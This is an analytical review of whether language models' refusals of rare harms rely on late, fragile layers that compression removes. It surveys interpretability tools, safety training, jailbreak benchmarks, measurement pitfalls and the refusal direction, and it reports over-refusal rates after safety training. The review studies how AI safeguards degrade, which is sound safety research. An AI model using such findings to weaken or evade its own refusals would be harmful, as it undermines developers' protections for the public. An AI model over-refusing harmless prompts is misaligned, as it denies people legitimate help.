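# Do safety behaviours for rare harms depend on deeper and more fragile computation?

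## The question and the terms it depends on

Large language models are neural networks that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them to decline requests for dangerous help, which is called refusal. Developers also use compression, a general name for methods that let a model run with less memory or computation, such as storing its numbers less precisely, deleting parts of the model or stopping the computation early. These methods usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and they can also change which requests a model refuses.

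A model predicts each token through a stack of layers, and there is evidence that rare words appear among its predictions at later layers than common words do. If a model also needs its later layers to recognise dangers that people seldom write about, a version that uses less computation might still refuse requests involving familiar dangers but begin to answer those involving obscure ones. A safety test made up mostly of familiar dangers would not show the difference.

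The hypothesis has several parts, any of which could be wrong. Checking them takes some knowledge of how a model computes, how it learns to refuse, and what each kind of compression changes. It also takes consistent use of terms, because "rare", "deep" and "fragile" each have several meanings in the research. If a meaning shifts between steps of the argument, the hypothesis looks better supported than it is.

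### What a layer does, and how to read one

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer layer as two modules in sequence. The attention module moves information between positions in the text, so the model's representation of "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the result at each position, often retrieving stored facts.

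Neither module replaces what came before. Each one adds its output to a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling, the rule is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. Followed back to the bottom of the stack, the sum shows that the stream at any layer equals the vector the token started with plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. Later layers read what earlier layers wrote, and information stays in place unless some layer actively deletes it.

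*VISIT* (2023), a paper on visualising this flow of information, describes how the model turns the vector into a prediction after the last layer. The model normalises the last vector, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Because each layer adds to a stream that stays the same size, a researcher can take the stream from a middle layer and apply the model's final step to it. This method, called the logit lens, gives the token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. However, a middle layer may hold information in a form that the final step cannot decode properly. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small learned translation for each layer, trained to bring the intermediate prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Barez and colleagues note that this translation can hide intermediate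 steps and make a layer's prediction resemble the final output more than it should.

The Jacobian lens estimates how the vector at a given layer influences the final output, averaged over many prompts. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is most informative at layers about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activations at one layer.

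A successful probe shows only that information can be recovered from a model's activations. The model may never use that information. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The logit lens and the tuned lens have the same limit. To show that a model depends on something at a given layer, a researcher has to change the activations there and see whether the output changes. Much of the evidence about rare words and harmful requests comes from lenses and probes, so this limit matters a good deal for the hypothesis.

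### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only learned to predict text refuses few harmful requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured this on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts, many of them disguised. Before the team trained it further, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the prompts. The team then trained it with several methods on a mixture of about 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 harmless ones.

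The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. For a request $x$ and a target reply $y$, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which falls as the model gives higher probability to each token of the target reply. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the whole objective as a weighted mixture, with weight $\alpha$ on refusing harmful requests and $1-\alpha$ on answering benign ones. A larger $\alpha$ favours safety and may cost usefulness. Surprisingly few refusals are enough. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training set with around 5% refusal examples often produces safe replies to around 95% of toxic prompts.

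In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning reduced the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, from 65.5% to 34.3%. ORPO, a preference method that trains on pairs of a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, reduced it to 1.2%. ORPO needed paired data, so its training set was somewhat different, but the gap is large. Both methods helped much less on 2,000 adversarial prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, where fine-tuning reduced the rate from 55.5% to 47.8% and ORPO reduced it to 21.8%.

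*RISA* (2026) traces older forms of preference training from reinforcement learning on human comparisons, where a separate reward model learns which replies people prefer, to direct preference optimization, which learns from the comparisons without a reward model. *RISA* also warns that too much safety training makes models refuse safe prompts, which is known as over-refusal. Nguyen and colleagues' results on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, support this. The base Llama model refused 6.0% of the prompts, the fine-tuned version 59.6% and the ORPO version 34.4%.

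Commercial developers have moved away from a simple choice between answering and declining. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's approach. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, that has a written policy. In the supervised stage, the model learns to reason about the policy before it replies. In the reinforcement stage, its reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe reply gets no reward however useful it is. The model can therefore get a high reward on a delicate question by giving general information and leaving out the operational detail.

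A model trained in this way may decline less often without doing more harm. Its refusal rate (the share of harmful requests it declines) and its unsafe-response rate need not add up to 100%, so a fall in one is only indirect evidence of a rise in the other.

A few thousand safety examples cannot cover every danger, so when a model refuses a topic that none of them mentioned, it is generalising from the ones that did appear. The training objective does not determine which features of those examples the model relies on. It might have learned to recognise specific dangers, or it might equally have learned what malicious requests generally look like, in which case the obscurity of the topic would hardly matter.

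### Six ways to make a model cheaper

*Early exit* produces the output from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. It works like the logit lens, applying the model's final step to an unfinished stream, and uses the result as the output. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), a study of how such shortcuts affect safety, mentions a system called CALM that picks the exit layer based on the model's confidence in its prediction.

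*Layer skipping* lets a token bypass chosen layers while the model runs and continue through later ones, so the last layers can still process it. A small trained component called the router usually chooses which layers each token skips. FlexiDepth, one of the systems that Li and Harris test, can bypass whole layers only in the upper half of a 32-layer Llama model.

*Layer removal*, or depth pruning, deletes whole layers permanently and for every token. Developers commonly score the layers on a sample of text and delete those that matter least to the output. In Li and Harris's comparison, a method called ShortGPT keeps 24 of 32 layers.

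*Weight pruning* keeps every layer but sets some of the individual weights, the learned numbers inside the layers, to zero. In some versions, any weight can be set to zero until a target share is reached. Others follow a fixed pattern. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026), which compares eleven compression methods, describes a pattern that keeps two of every four consecutive weights.

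*Quantization* stores weights or activations with fewer bits, which rounds their values. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Quantization keeps all the layers but makes each one slightly inaccurate.

*Distillation* trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a teacher's outputs. Google trained Gemma-2-9B this way, with a larger model as the teacher. The student is a new network, so it may never acquire something the teacher had, which is different from losing it.

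These methods affect late layers differently. Early exit skips the final layers by design, while layer skipping and layer removal affect late layers only if those are the ones chosen. Quantization usually changes every layer, so if it hurt refusals of rare harms in particular, layer position alone would not explain why.

### The argument

Stated in full, the hypothesis has three premises and a conclusion.

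1. A model settles rare concepts in later layers than common ones.
2. To refuse a rare harm, a model must first settle the rare concept that makes the request harmful.
3. Compression does the most damage to late computation or to rare knowledge.
4. So a compressed model loses its refusals of rare harms first.

The premise about layers rests mainly on work like *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), which used the tuned lens to find the layer at which a model's eventual prediction first reaches the top rank. In two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, words like "the" reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. These are words the model is about to write, whereas the name of a danger is usually in the user's request, where the model reads it. A word can be hard to predict but easy to understand, so the argument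 holds only if "settled" applies both to words the model predicts and to words it reads.

The premise about refusal matters most. Someone asked for help with an unfamiliar poison can decline without knowing the substance, because the word "poison" is enough. If models work in the same way, they can still refuse even when the rare concept never becomes clear. Li and Harris found cases where harmful intent was already detectable in earlier layers, but running or skipping a single later layer still changed whether the reply was safe. Refusal therefore seems to depend on something in the later layers that recognition does not. But this would apply to common harms as well, so it gives no reason to expect refusals of rare harms to fail first.

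The premise about compression contains an "or", so the hypothesis is two hypotheses. The first is that refusals of rare harms depend on late layers, so a shortcut that removes those layers also removes the refusals. The second is that a model stores rare knowledge in a weak form that rounding or pruning easily destroys, whichever layers hold it. The second hypothesis does not need the premise about layers, so evidence that quantization harms refusals of obscure dangers would support it without supporting or weakening the first.

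Some evidence counts against both versions. When Li and Harris restored skipped layers one at a time, restoring some layers lowered the unsafe-response rate and restoring others raised it, so more computation was not always safer. Wu and colleagues tested the storage idea on ordinary facts and found that compressed models mostly kept a larger share of obscure facts than of well-known ones, the reverse of what premise 3 requires. They did not test refusals, though, which a model could handle differently from facts.

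Even if the conclusion holds, a model that no longer understands an obscure danger may also be unable to give useful help with it. It would then stop refusing but give wrong or empty answers. A low refusal rate on rare harms would be a real change in behaviour, but it could overstate the danger unless someone also checked the content of the answers.

### Rare, deep and fragile

Language researchers call the frequent items in a distribution its head and the infrequent ones its tail, but the items differ between studies. Gupta and colleagues use the terms for tokens, which are roughly words. They ranked each model's vocabulary by frequency in English Wikipedia and put every token outside the top 1,000 in the rarest of four groups. That group makes up 35 to 40% of the text and includes many ordinary nouns and verbs, so a result about it may not hold for the name of an obscure toxin.

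A fact can be rare even when every word in it is common. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reviewed research on such facts in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and found no agreed definition. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail, and they sort such knowledge into seldom-written languages and dialects, under-represented cultures, specialist fields, and periods that the training text covers poorly.

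A topic can be rare in safety training but common in training text. For example, crime novels and history books may discuss a method of poisoning at length while none of a model's refusal examples mentions it. The reverse can happen if developers write many safety examples about a technical danger that hardly appears on the web. For this hypothesis, a rare harm is a dangerous topic that is rare in either training text or safety training, and anyone reporting a result has to specify which.

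The two kinds of rarity may even have opposite effects. Badhe and colleagues report that heavily tuned models also give safety refusals to obscure but harmless questions. If unfamiliarity itself makes such a model cautious, the model could refuse some rare harms more readily than common ones.

User requests follow yet another distribution. Yuan and colleagues drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic, and more than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, a category that includes biological and cyber risks. A question about a pathogen can therefore belong to the most common category of safety-related request and still depend on facts that are very rare in the training text. A request can also be rare because of its language, even when the harm is common. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that models are more likely to produce unsafe content in languages with little training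 text.

Finally, an output can be rare because the model gives it low probability. Common sampling methods discard the least likely tokens, and Badhe and colleagues point out that correct but unusual answers can disappear this way. This kind of rarity is a property of the reply and the sampling method, and the topic itself may be common.

"Deep" has three meanings that are easy to confuse. Layer depth is how far through the model's layers a computation takes place, relative to the total number of layers. Layer 20 is past the middle of a 32-layer model but a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one. Some researchers call safety training shallow when refusal depends on the first few tokens of the reply. Even the first token passes through every layer in an uncompressed model, so a refusal that is shallow in this sense can still depend on late layers. People also call reasoning deep when a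 model writes out many steps before it answers, as the OpenAI models do when they consult a policy. Each token of this reasoning passes through the layers separately, so the model may have further chances to detect a danger it missed at first.

A behaviour is fragile in one sense if a small change destroys it. Nguyen and colleagues use the word this way for refusal that is concentrated in a few components of the network, where damage to a small area could be enough. A behaviour is fragile in another sense if changes to the model damage it more than other behaviours. If light quantization removed a third of refusals for common and rare harms alike, refusal would be fragile in the first sense, but this would not support the hypothesis. If only severe compression removed any refusals, and nearly all of those it removed were about rare harms, the hypothesis would be right even though those refusals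 were quite hard to break. How strongly the original model favoured refusing a given request may affect both kinds of fragility.

### Points lost and share kept

Whether an effect is "out of proportion" can depend on how it is measured. For example, a hypothetical model might refuse 90% of requests about common harms and 40% of requests about rare ones before compression, and 72% and 30% afterwards.

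| | Common harms | Rare harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before compression | 90% | 40% |
| Refusal rate after compression | 72% | 30% |
| Percentage points lost | 18 | 10 |
| Retention (after divided by before) | 80% | 75% |
| Requests not refused | 10% to 28% | 60% to 70% |
| Growth in requests not refused | 2.8 times | 1.17 times |

The score for common harms fell by more percentage points (absolute loss), but the score for rare harms had lower retention, which is the compressed model's score divided by the original's. Both calculations are correct and use the same four numbers, so someone could report retention to support the hypothesis or absolute loss to reject it.

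Counting failures instead of successes changes the comparison again. The number of requests about common harms that get past the model nearly triples, while the number about rare harms grows by a sixth. This problem is familiar in public health. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) compared rich and poor women in 43 countries. In Brazil, poor women were over 20 times more likely than rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, but for the same births, rich women were only 1.38 times more likely to have one.

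Houweling and colleagues also show that both absolute and relative gaps depend on the overall level of the outcome, partly for mathematical reasons. A model that refuses 10% of some class of requests can lose at most 10 percentage points, so a small absolute loss on rare harms may only reflect a low refusal rate before compression. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* found that ratios are more sensitive when the denominator is small. If a model refused 8 of 200 rare-harm prompts before compression and 6 afterwards, its retention would be 75%, the same as in the table, but the whole effect would be two prompts.

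A third measure is the rate that remains, but Wu and colleagues' results on factual knowledge show that it can mislead. Compression mostly removed a larger share of their models' accuracy on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. The compressed models still answered questions about well-known subjects more accurately, at least until compression was so severe that accuracy collapsed altogether, because the original models had been much more accurate on those subjects. Someone who looked only at the compressed models would wrongly conclude that compression had done more damage to knowledge of obscure subjects.

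The same confusion could easily arise with refusals. After compression, the invented model answers 70% of rare-harm requests and 28% of common-harm requests. But it already answered 60% of the rare-harm requests before compression, so most of the problem comes from the safety training, and a better compression method would recover only 10 percentage points.

An overall refusal rate cannot test the hypothesis, because a model could lose its refusals of rare harms and become stricter about common ones with little change in the total. Wu and colleagues found a similar offset in a 3-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its bias score rose by about 6 points on examples about men and fell by about 4 on examples about women, while the overall score barely changed.

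The strength of the compression matters too, because "first" in the conclusion implies an order, and one compressed model shows the effect at only one level of compression. When Wu and colleagues deleted layers with ShortGPT, the difference in retention between well-known and obscure facts was widest with 10 to 15% of the layers removed. It narrowed at 25%, where little accuracy of any kind was left, so a study that tested only the harshest setting would have found hardly any difference. To support the claim that refusals of rare harms fail first, a study therefore has to report the rates before and after compression for both rare and common harms, at more than one level of compression, and say whether "first" refers to points lost, retention or the growth in unsafe answers.

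## Are rare words and facts settled in later layers?

Premise 1 is that a model settles rare concepts in later layers than common ones. The general idea comes from earlier research on image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "bird" or "clock". In that research, classifiers settled difficult pictures in later layers, and rarity was only one of several things that made a picture difficult.

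### Hard examples settle late

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, asked how many layers a classifier needs before its answer stops changing. After each layer, they compared a picture's activations with those of the training pictures and took the most common category among the 30 most similar. A picture's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this category matches the network's final answer at every remaining layer.

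Pictures that settled in early layers were mostly typical members of their category, such as small garden birds. Those that settled in later layers included mislabelled pictures, unclear photographs and members of rare sub-groups. The networks also took longer to learn the late-settling pictures and classified them less accurately.

They also found a correlation of −0.70 between prediction depth and output margin in one network. The output margin is the gap between a classifier's highest and second-highest scores, and when it is small, a small disturbance could change the answer. Answers that settled in later layers tended to have smaller margins. If language models behave the same way, the two versions of the hypothesis (one about missing layers, one about weakly stored knowledge) would often apply to the same requests.

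But later layers did not always improve the answer. Some pictures resembled both their own category and another one, and the network often classified them correctly in its middle layers but incorrectly in its final answer. For the 100 most extreme cases, using the vote at layer 4 instead of the final answer raised accuracy from 25% to 98%.

### Reading an unfinished prediction

To measure prediction depth in a language model, a researcher has to read its next-token prediction at every layer. The logit lens and the tuned lens both do this, and their formulas show what each one assumes. Let $u_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, $L$ the last layer, and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the final vector into one score per token. Starting from any layer $\ell$, the model's final scores are

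$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

This assumption is crude because later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and different layers may represent the same information in different directions. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the resulting bias by averaging each token's probability over many texts. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens averages differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the difference between a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

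Their tuned lens adds a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector stands in for what the missing layers add on average, and the matrix translates from one layer's directions to those the final step expects. The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to minimise

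$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_v p(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(v\mid x)}{q_\ell(v\mid x)}\right]$$

where $p$ is the model's final prediction for text $x$, $q_\ell$ is the lens's prediction at layer $\ell$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The sum is called the KL divergence, and it is zero when the two predictions are identical. Because the target is the model's own output, the lens takes no account of whether the final prediction is correct.

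Belrose and colleagues used this tool to measure prediction depth in Pythia-12B, a model with 143 saved versions from different points in its training. On multiple-choice tasks, answers that took longer to stabilise during training also tended to settle in later layers, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 depending on the task.

That suggests an indirect argument for premise 1. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found that models learn tokens at different times, broadly in order of frequency. If models learn rare tokens late in training, and late-learned answers settle in late layers, then perhaps rare tokens settle in late layers too. But some of these correlations are weak, so token frequency and depth may not be correlated at all. Measuring both in the same experiment would be a better test.

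### Common words come first

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B while each model predicted the next token of unfinished Wikipedia passages. They sorted the top prediction at every layer into one of four groups by token frequency. The first group contains the ten most frequent tokens, which make up 23 to 25% of Wikipedia's text. The second contains the next 90, which make up another 16 to 20%, and the third contains the next 900, which make up another 16 to 21%. The fourth contains all other tokens.

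At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about 33% at the last layer. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent made up about 10% of top predictions in the early layers and roughly four times that share at the end.

Nearly 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most common words had changed by the final layer, as had close to 100% of those outside the top 100. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have gathered little of the context, so the most common words are the best guess, and later layers replace them with words that fit the passage.

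By a rough calculation from these figures, if 75% of first-layer predictions are top-ten tokens and a fifth of those match the final prediction, about 15% of all final predictions are top-ten tokens that were already in place at layer 1. Top-ten tokens make up 33% of final predictions, so nearly half of them were in place at layer 1, compared with almost none of the final predictions from outside the top 100.

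The results by part of speech agree. The averages given earlier, which put words like "the" well before nouns and verbs, are for the first time a word reaches the top rank. Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they counted the last time instead. They also checked what would happen if the model stopped early. At layer 10, the top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the final one when the final one was a function word or a punctuation mark. But they read layer 10 with the tuned lens, so this check relies on the same tool as the result it is meant to confirm.

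### Predictable or frequent?

Function words are frequent, but they are also easy to predict from the grammar of a sentence. The results on facts help to separate frequency from predictability. Gupta and colleagues gave the models factual prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and recorded when each token of a correct answer first reached the top rank.

| Token of the answer | Average layer in Pythia-6.9B |
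|---|---|
| Only token of a one-token answer | 15 |
| First token of a three-token answer | 27 |
| Second token | 20 |
| Third token | 12 |

The number of layers a model needs to settle on a token seems to depend on how predictable the token is in context. Frequency probably matters mostly because frequent words are often predictable. For example, "City" is not much more common than "New", but it is far easier to predict when it follows "New York". An obscure chemical name usually takes several tokens, so by this pattern a model would need many layers to predict its first token and fewer to predict the rest.

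The experiment grouped facts by the length of the answer and did not compare famous facts with obscure ones. It also included only answers the model got right, which excluded facts too obscure for the model to know. When Gupta and colleagues looked at wrong answers separately, multi-token answers no longer took more layers than one-token answers. They suggest that recalling an incorrect fact takes less effort. If so, a model that never learned an obscure fact might settle on a wrong answer fairly early, contrary to premise 1.

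Gupta and colleagues' lens results suggested that on multiple-choice tasks, models bring the valid options to the top ranks in the first half of their layers and choose between them in the second half. They checked this without the lens by using activation patching, which involves copying activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They copied activations from a question about whether a sentence was positive or negative into a run on an exam question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones.

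In three of the models, the switch happened at roughly the layer the lens had indicated. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed it too late, partly because "neutral", which was not a valid option, also ranked highly in the middle layers. The test is good evidence that models make some choices in their later layers, but all the options were common tokens, so it does not show that rare tokens are settled later than common ones.

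### Does the lens add the common words itself?

There is a reason to doubt the first-layer figures. Suppose a layer contained no information about the next token. The lens would then have to give the same probabilities for every text, and the ones that minimise its training loss are the average of the model's final predictions:

$$q_\ell(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,p(v\mid x)\,]$$

The top token in that average would be a very common one, such as "the". So a layer with no information about the next token would look the same through a tuned lens as a layer that promotes "the".

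Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens is biased towards frequent tokens, but two of their arguments against this don't settle the question. The first is that the lens is trained with the same loss at every layer, yet common tokens dominate only in the early ones. That pattern also follows from the argument above, because information is scarce only in the early layers. The second is that the lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does. This would be true even for a layer with no information, since its best prediction is each token's average probability.

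Their third reply is stronger. They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B and counted "the" a thousand times less often in the training loss. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This makes it less likely that the lens produces common tokens only because they were so common in its training data, but they made this change for only one token.

The logit lens gives very different results, with tokens from outside the top 1,000 dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to two causes: the logit lens fails to decode those layers, and the rarest group contains tens of thousands of tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured a large bias in the logit lens, which supports Gupta and colleagues' decision to trust the tuned lens more.

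Nouns and verbs still become readable later than function words even if the lens supplies a default answer, but the default would exaggerate the gap. A default of "the" is correct whenever the final prediction is "the", so common words would seem to settle earlier than they really do. Luck probably does not explain all of the early correct guesses, because "the" makes up only 4 to 5% of the text, while about 20% of the first-layer guesses from the top ten survived. The first layer therefore seems to contribute some real information.

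Where the default comes from matters little for early exit. A model that has to produce its output from an early layer will get common words right more often than rare ones.

### Words the model reads

A refusal usually begins with very common words, such as "I can't help with that", and these can be the same whether the user asked about a famous poison or an obscure one. The evidence on outputs therefore gives no direct reason to expect refusals of rare harms to settle in later layers. If these refusals do need more depth, the model must be using the extra layers to understand the request.

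Older research does not suggest that rare input words are settled in later layers. For *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained small six-layer models and measured how much each token's representation changed from one layer to the next. In their language model, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones at every layer, although the difference faded towards the top. Frequent tokens may change more because a word like "it" means little without context, whereas a rare word carries more meaning on its own.

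Voita and colleagues also measured how much a token influences the others in its sentence, by preventing them from attending to it at one layer. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. The effect was extreme at every layer of the language model, but no longer extreme when the team randomly replaced 10% of the input words during training, so overfitting may explain part of it.

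However, the amount a representation changes doesn't measure recognition. A rare word's representation could also stay nearly the same because the model has learned little about the word.

In *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) measured how unusual each token's activations were compared with normal text at the same layer. In the lower layers, the tokens with unusual activations were mainly infrequent ones, but this relationship weakened in higher layers. Grammatical errors also stood out at earlier layers than errors of meaning. So a model may detect an unfamiliar word in its early layers but need more layers to identify what is odd about a sentence. Li's models included BERT and RoBERTa, which process text in both directions, unlike the models behind chatbots.

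### When does a model know what a name refers to?

Newer studies have looked for the layers at which models identify entities, which include dangerous substances, people and places. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mentions of the same entity have similar representations and mentions of different entities have distinct ones. Across five models, the separation was clearest at about 20% of layer depth, which is layers 6 to 8 in Llama-2 7B. The model's representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together in earlier layers but clearly separate by layer 8.

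Models seem to work out what a long name refers to gradually, over successive layers. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a method that inserts a representation from one prompt into another and has the model describe it. In one example, the representation from layer 5 produced a description of the title Princess of Wales in general, rather than a particular person. The descriptions from later layers reflected progressively more of the words in the name.

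These results show what information a layer contains, but the model may not use it. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) also changed the activations. For each of 200 popular entities, they searched Qwen2.5-7B for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to that entity. For 99% of the entities, that neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

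Reversing the effect of the neuron for Barack Obama lowered the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump barely moved. Suppressing an entity's neuron had a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities. The researchers also replaced names with a placeholder and activated the matching neuron there. On questions the model could normally answer, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated the neuron for a different entity. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models they tested.

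A model can recognise what a question is about many layers before it settles on an answer. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tracked both using only the sign (positive or negative) of each number in the residual stream. They could detect broad concepts from the first few layers, but the specific answer to a question was easiest to read at 74 to 89% of layer depth. For a prompt about the capital of France, the representation was close to words like "capital" and "city" by 12% depth. Several candidate cities, including London and Madrid, had appeared by 38%, and Paris became dominant only at about 75%.

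Gupta and colleagues mostly measured the late part of this process, when the model settles on a word to produce. Recognising a danger in a prompt is closer to the early part, although harmful intent may not become readable at the same layer as a name.

### Familiar names and obscure ones

None of these entity studies compares famous entities with obscure ones. Yona and colleagues deliberately chose popular entities and found the clearest effects for those. Sakata and colleagues left out any entity with fewer than five mentions in their data. Nalagatla and colleagues used categories such as animals and professions, with 50 single-token words in each. A rarely mentioned toxin whose name takes five tokens would be missing from all three studies.

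Such a name may take longer because the model has to combine more pieces and the name may have several forms. Sakata and colleagues found that models had trouble when an entity's names looked very different from one another. For example, the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, scored only 0.5 on a scale where 1 means complete separation from other entities. But a name can be long or have several forms without being rare. To isolate rarity, an experiment would have to compare famous and obscure entities whose names have the same number of tokens and are equally ambiguous, then use patching to find the layer at which the model starts to rely on each one.

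Premise 1 is therefore right about outputs on ordinary text. In models with 32 layers, common function words become readable roughly 15 layers before nouns and verbs, although the lens may exaggerate the gap and predictability may explain much of it. The experiments did not sort facts by fame, so it is still unknown whether obscure facts settle later than famous ones.

For inputs, premise 1 has much less support. Models identify familiar entities early, so they could take modestly longer on obscure ones and still identify them before the late layers. If an obscure name took twice as many layers as the names Sakata and colleagues studied, the model would still identify it about 40% of the way through its layers. FlexiDepth skips layers only in the upper half of the model, so it would leave that recognition intact.

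A model may also fail to identify a very obscure substance at any layer, because the name appeared too rarely in its training data. In that case, removing late layers could not remove this knowledge, because the full model never had it.

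## Where models recognise harm and decide to refuse

Premise 2 is that a model must identify the rare concept in a request before it can refuse. To refuse, a model has to represent what the request is about, that the request is harmful, and that the reply should be a refusal. A model asked about an obscure toxin might not know the name, might know the substance but miss the malicious purpose, or might recognise the harm and answer anyway. Rarity most obviously affects the first two steps, so the hypothesis depends on which steps need the late layers.

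### The topic

Some information about a prompt's topic is available in a model's earliest layers. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained probes to sort harmful prompts into ten categories, such as violence, privacy and controlled substances, using activations at the last token of the prompt. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a prompt from its category above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 27, the average score was already 0.903 at layer 0. Layer 22, which they selected as the best, reached only 0.937.

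A single layer allows only one round of attention, so the earliest probe was probably detecting individual words like "gun" or "password". Such a probe can detect dangers with familiar names, but it would miss an obscure compound whose name breaks into tokens that mean little on their own, because models combine the parts of a long name over several layers.

### The harm

Harmfulness can also be detected in a model's early layers. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two classifiers to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones using the activations at each layer of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They deliberately chose weak classifiers, reasoning that these could succeed only if the model had already done most of the processing needed to tell the prompts apart. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it, and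 passed 95% within a few more layers. Results were similar in base models, which had no safety training.

The harmful prompts came from public safety datasets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones, so a classifier could have scored well by telling the two styles of writing apart.

On harder tests, probes detect harm less accurately in the early layers than in some deeper ones. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), which used harmful prompts strengthened with attack techniques, probe accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. In *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data from the same source but only 65% on data from elsewhere. On unfamiliar harmful prompts, the probes did best in the intermediate layers. The early layers therefore seem to hold a rough judgement of harm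 that depends on familiar wording, and the middle layers a more general one. Recognising an unusual harm is more likely to require the more general judgement.

Research on newer models confirms that models can recognise harm before safety training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of base and safety-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. It probed what each attention module and each MLP added to the residual stream. Harmfulness was easier to read from the attention modules than from the MLPs, especially in early layers, and safety training did not systematically make harmfulness easier to read.

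If models learn to recognise harm from their general training text, they could have trouble recognising harms that are rare in that text. They should easily recognise harms that are rare only in safety training, and any weakness in those cases would lie in the link between recognition and refusal.

### A direction for refusal

The standard way to study that link comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

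$$r_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h_{\ell,i}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h_{\ell,i}(x)$$

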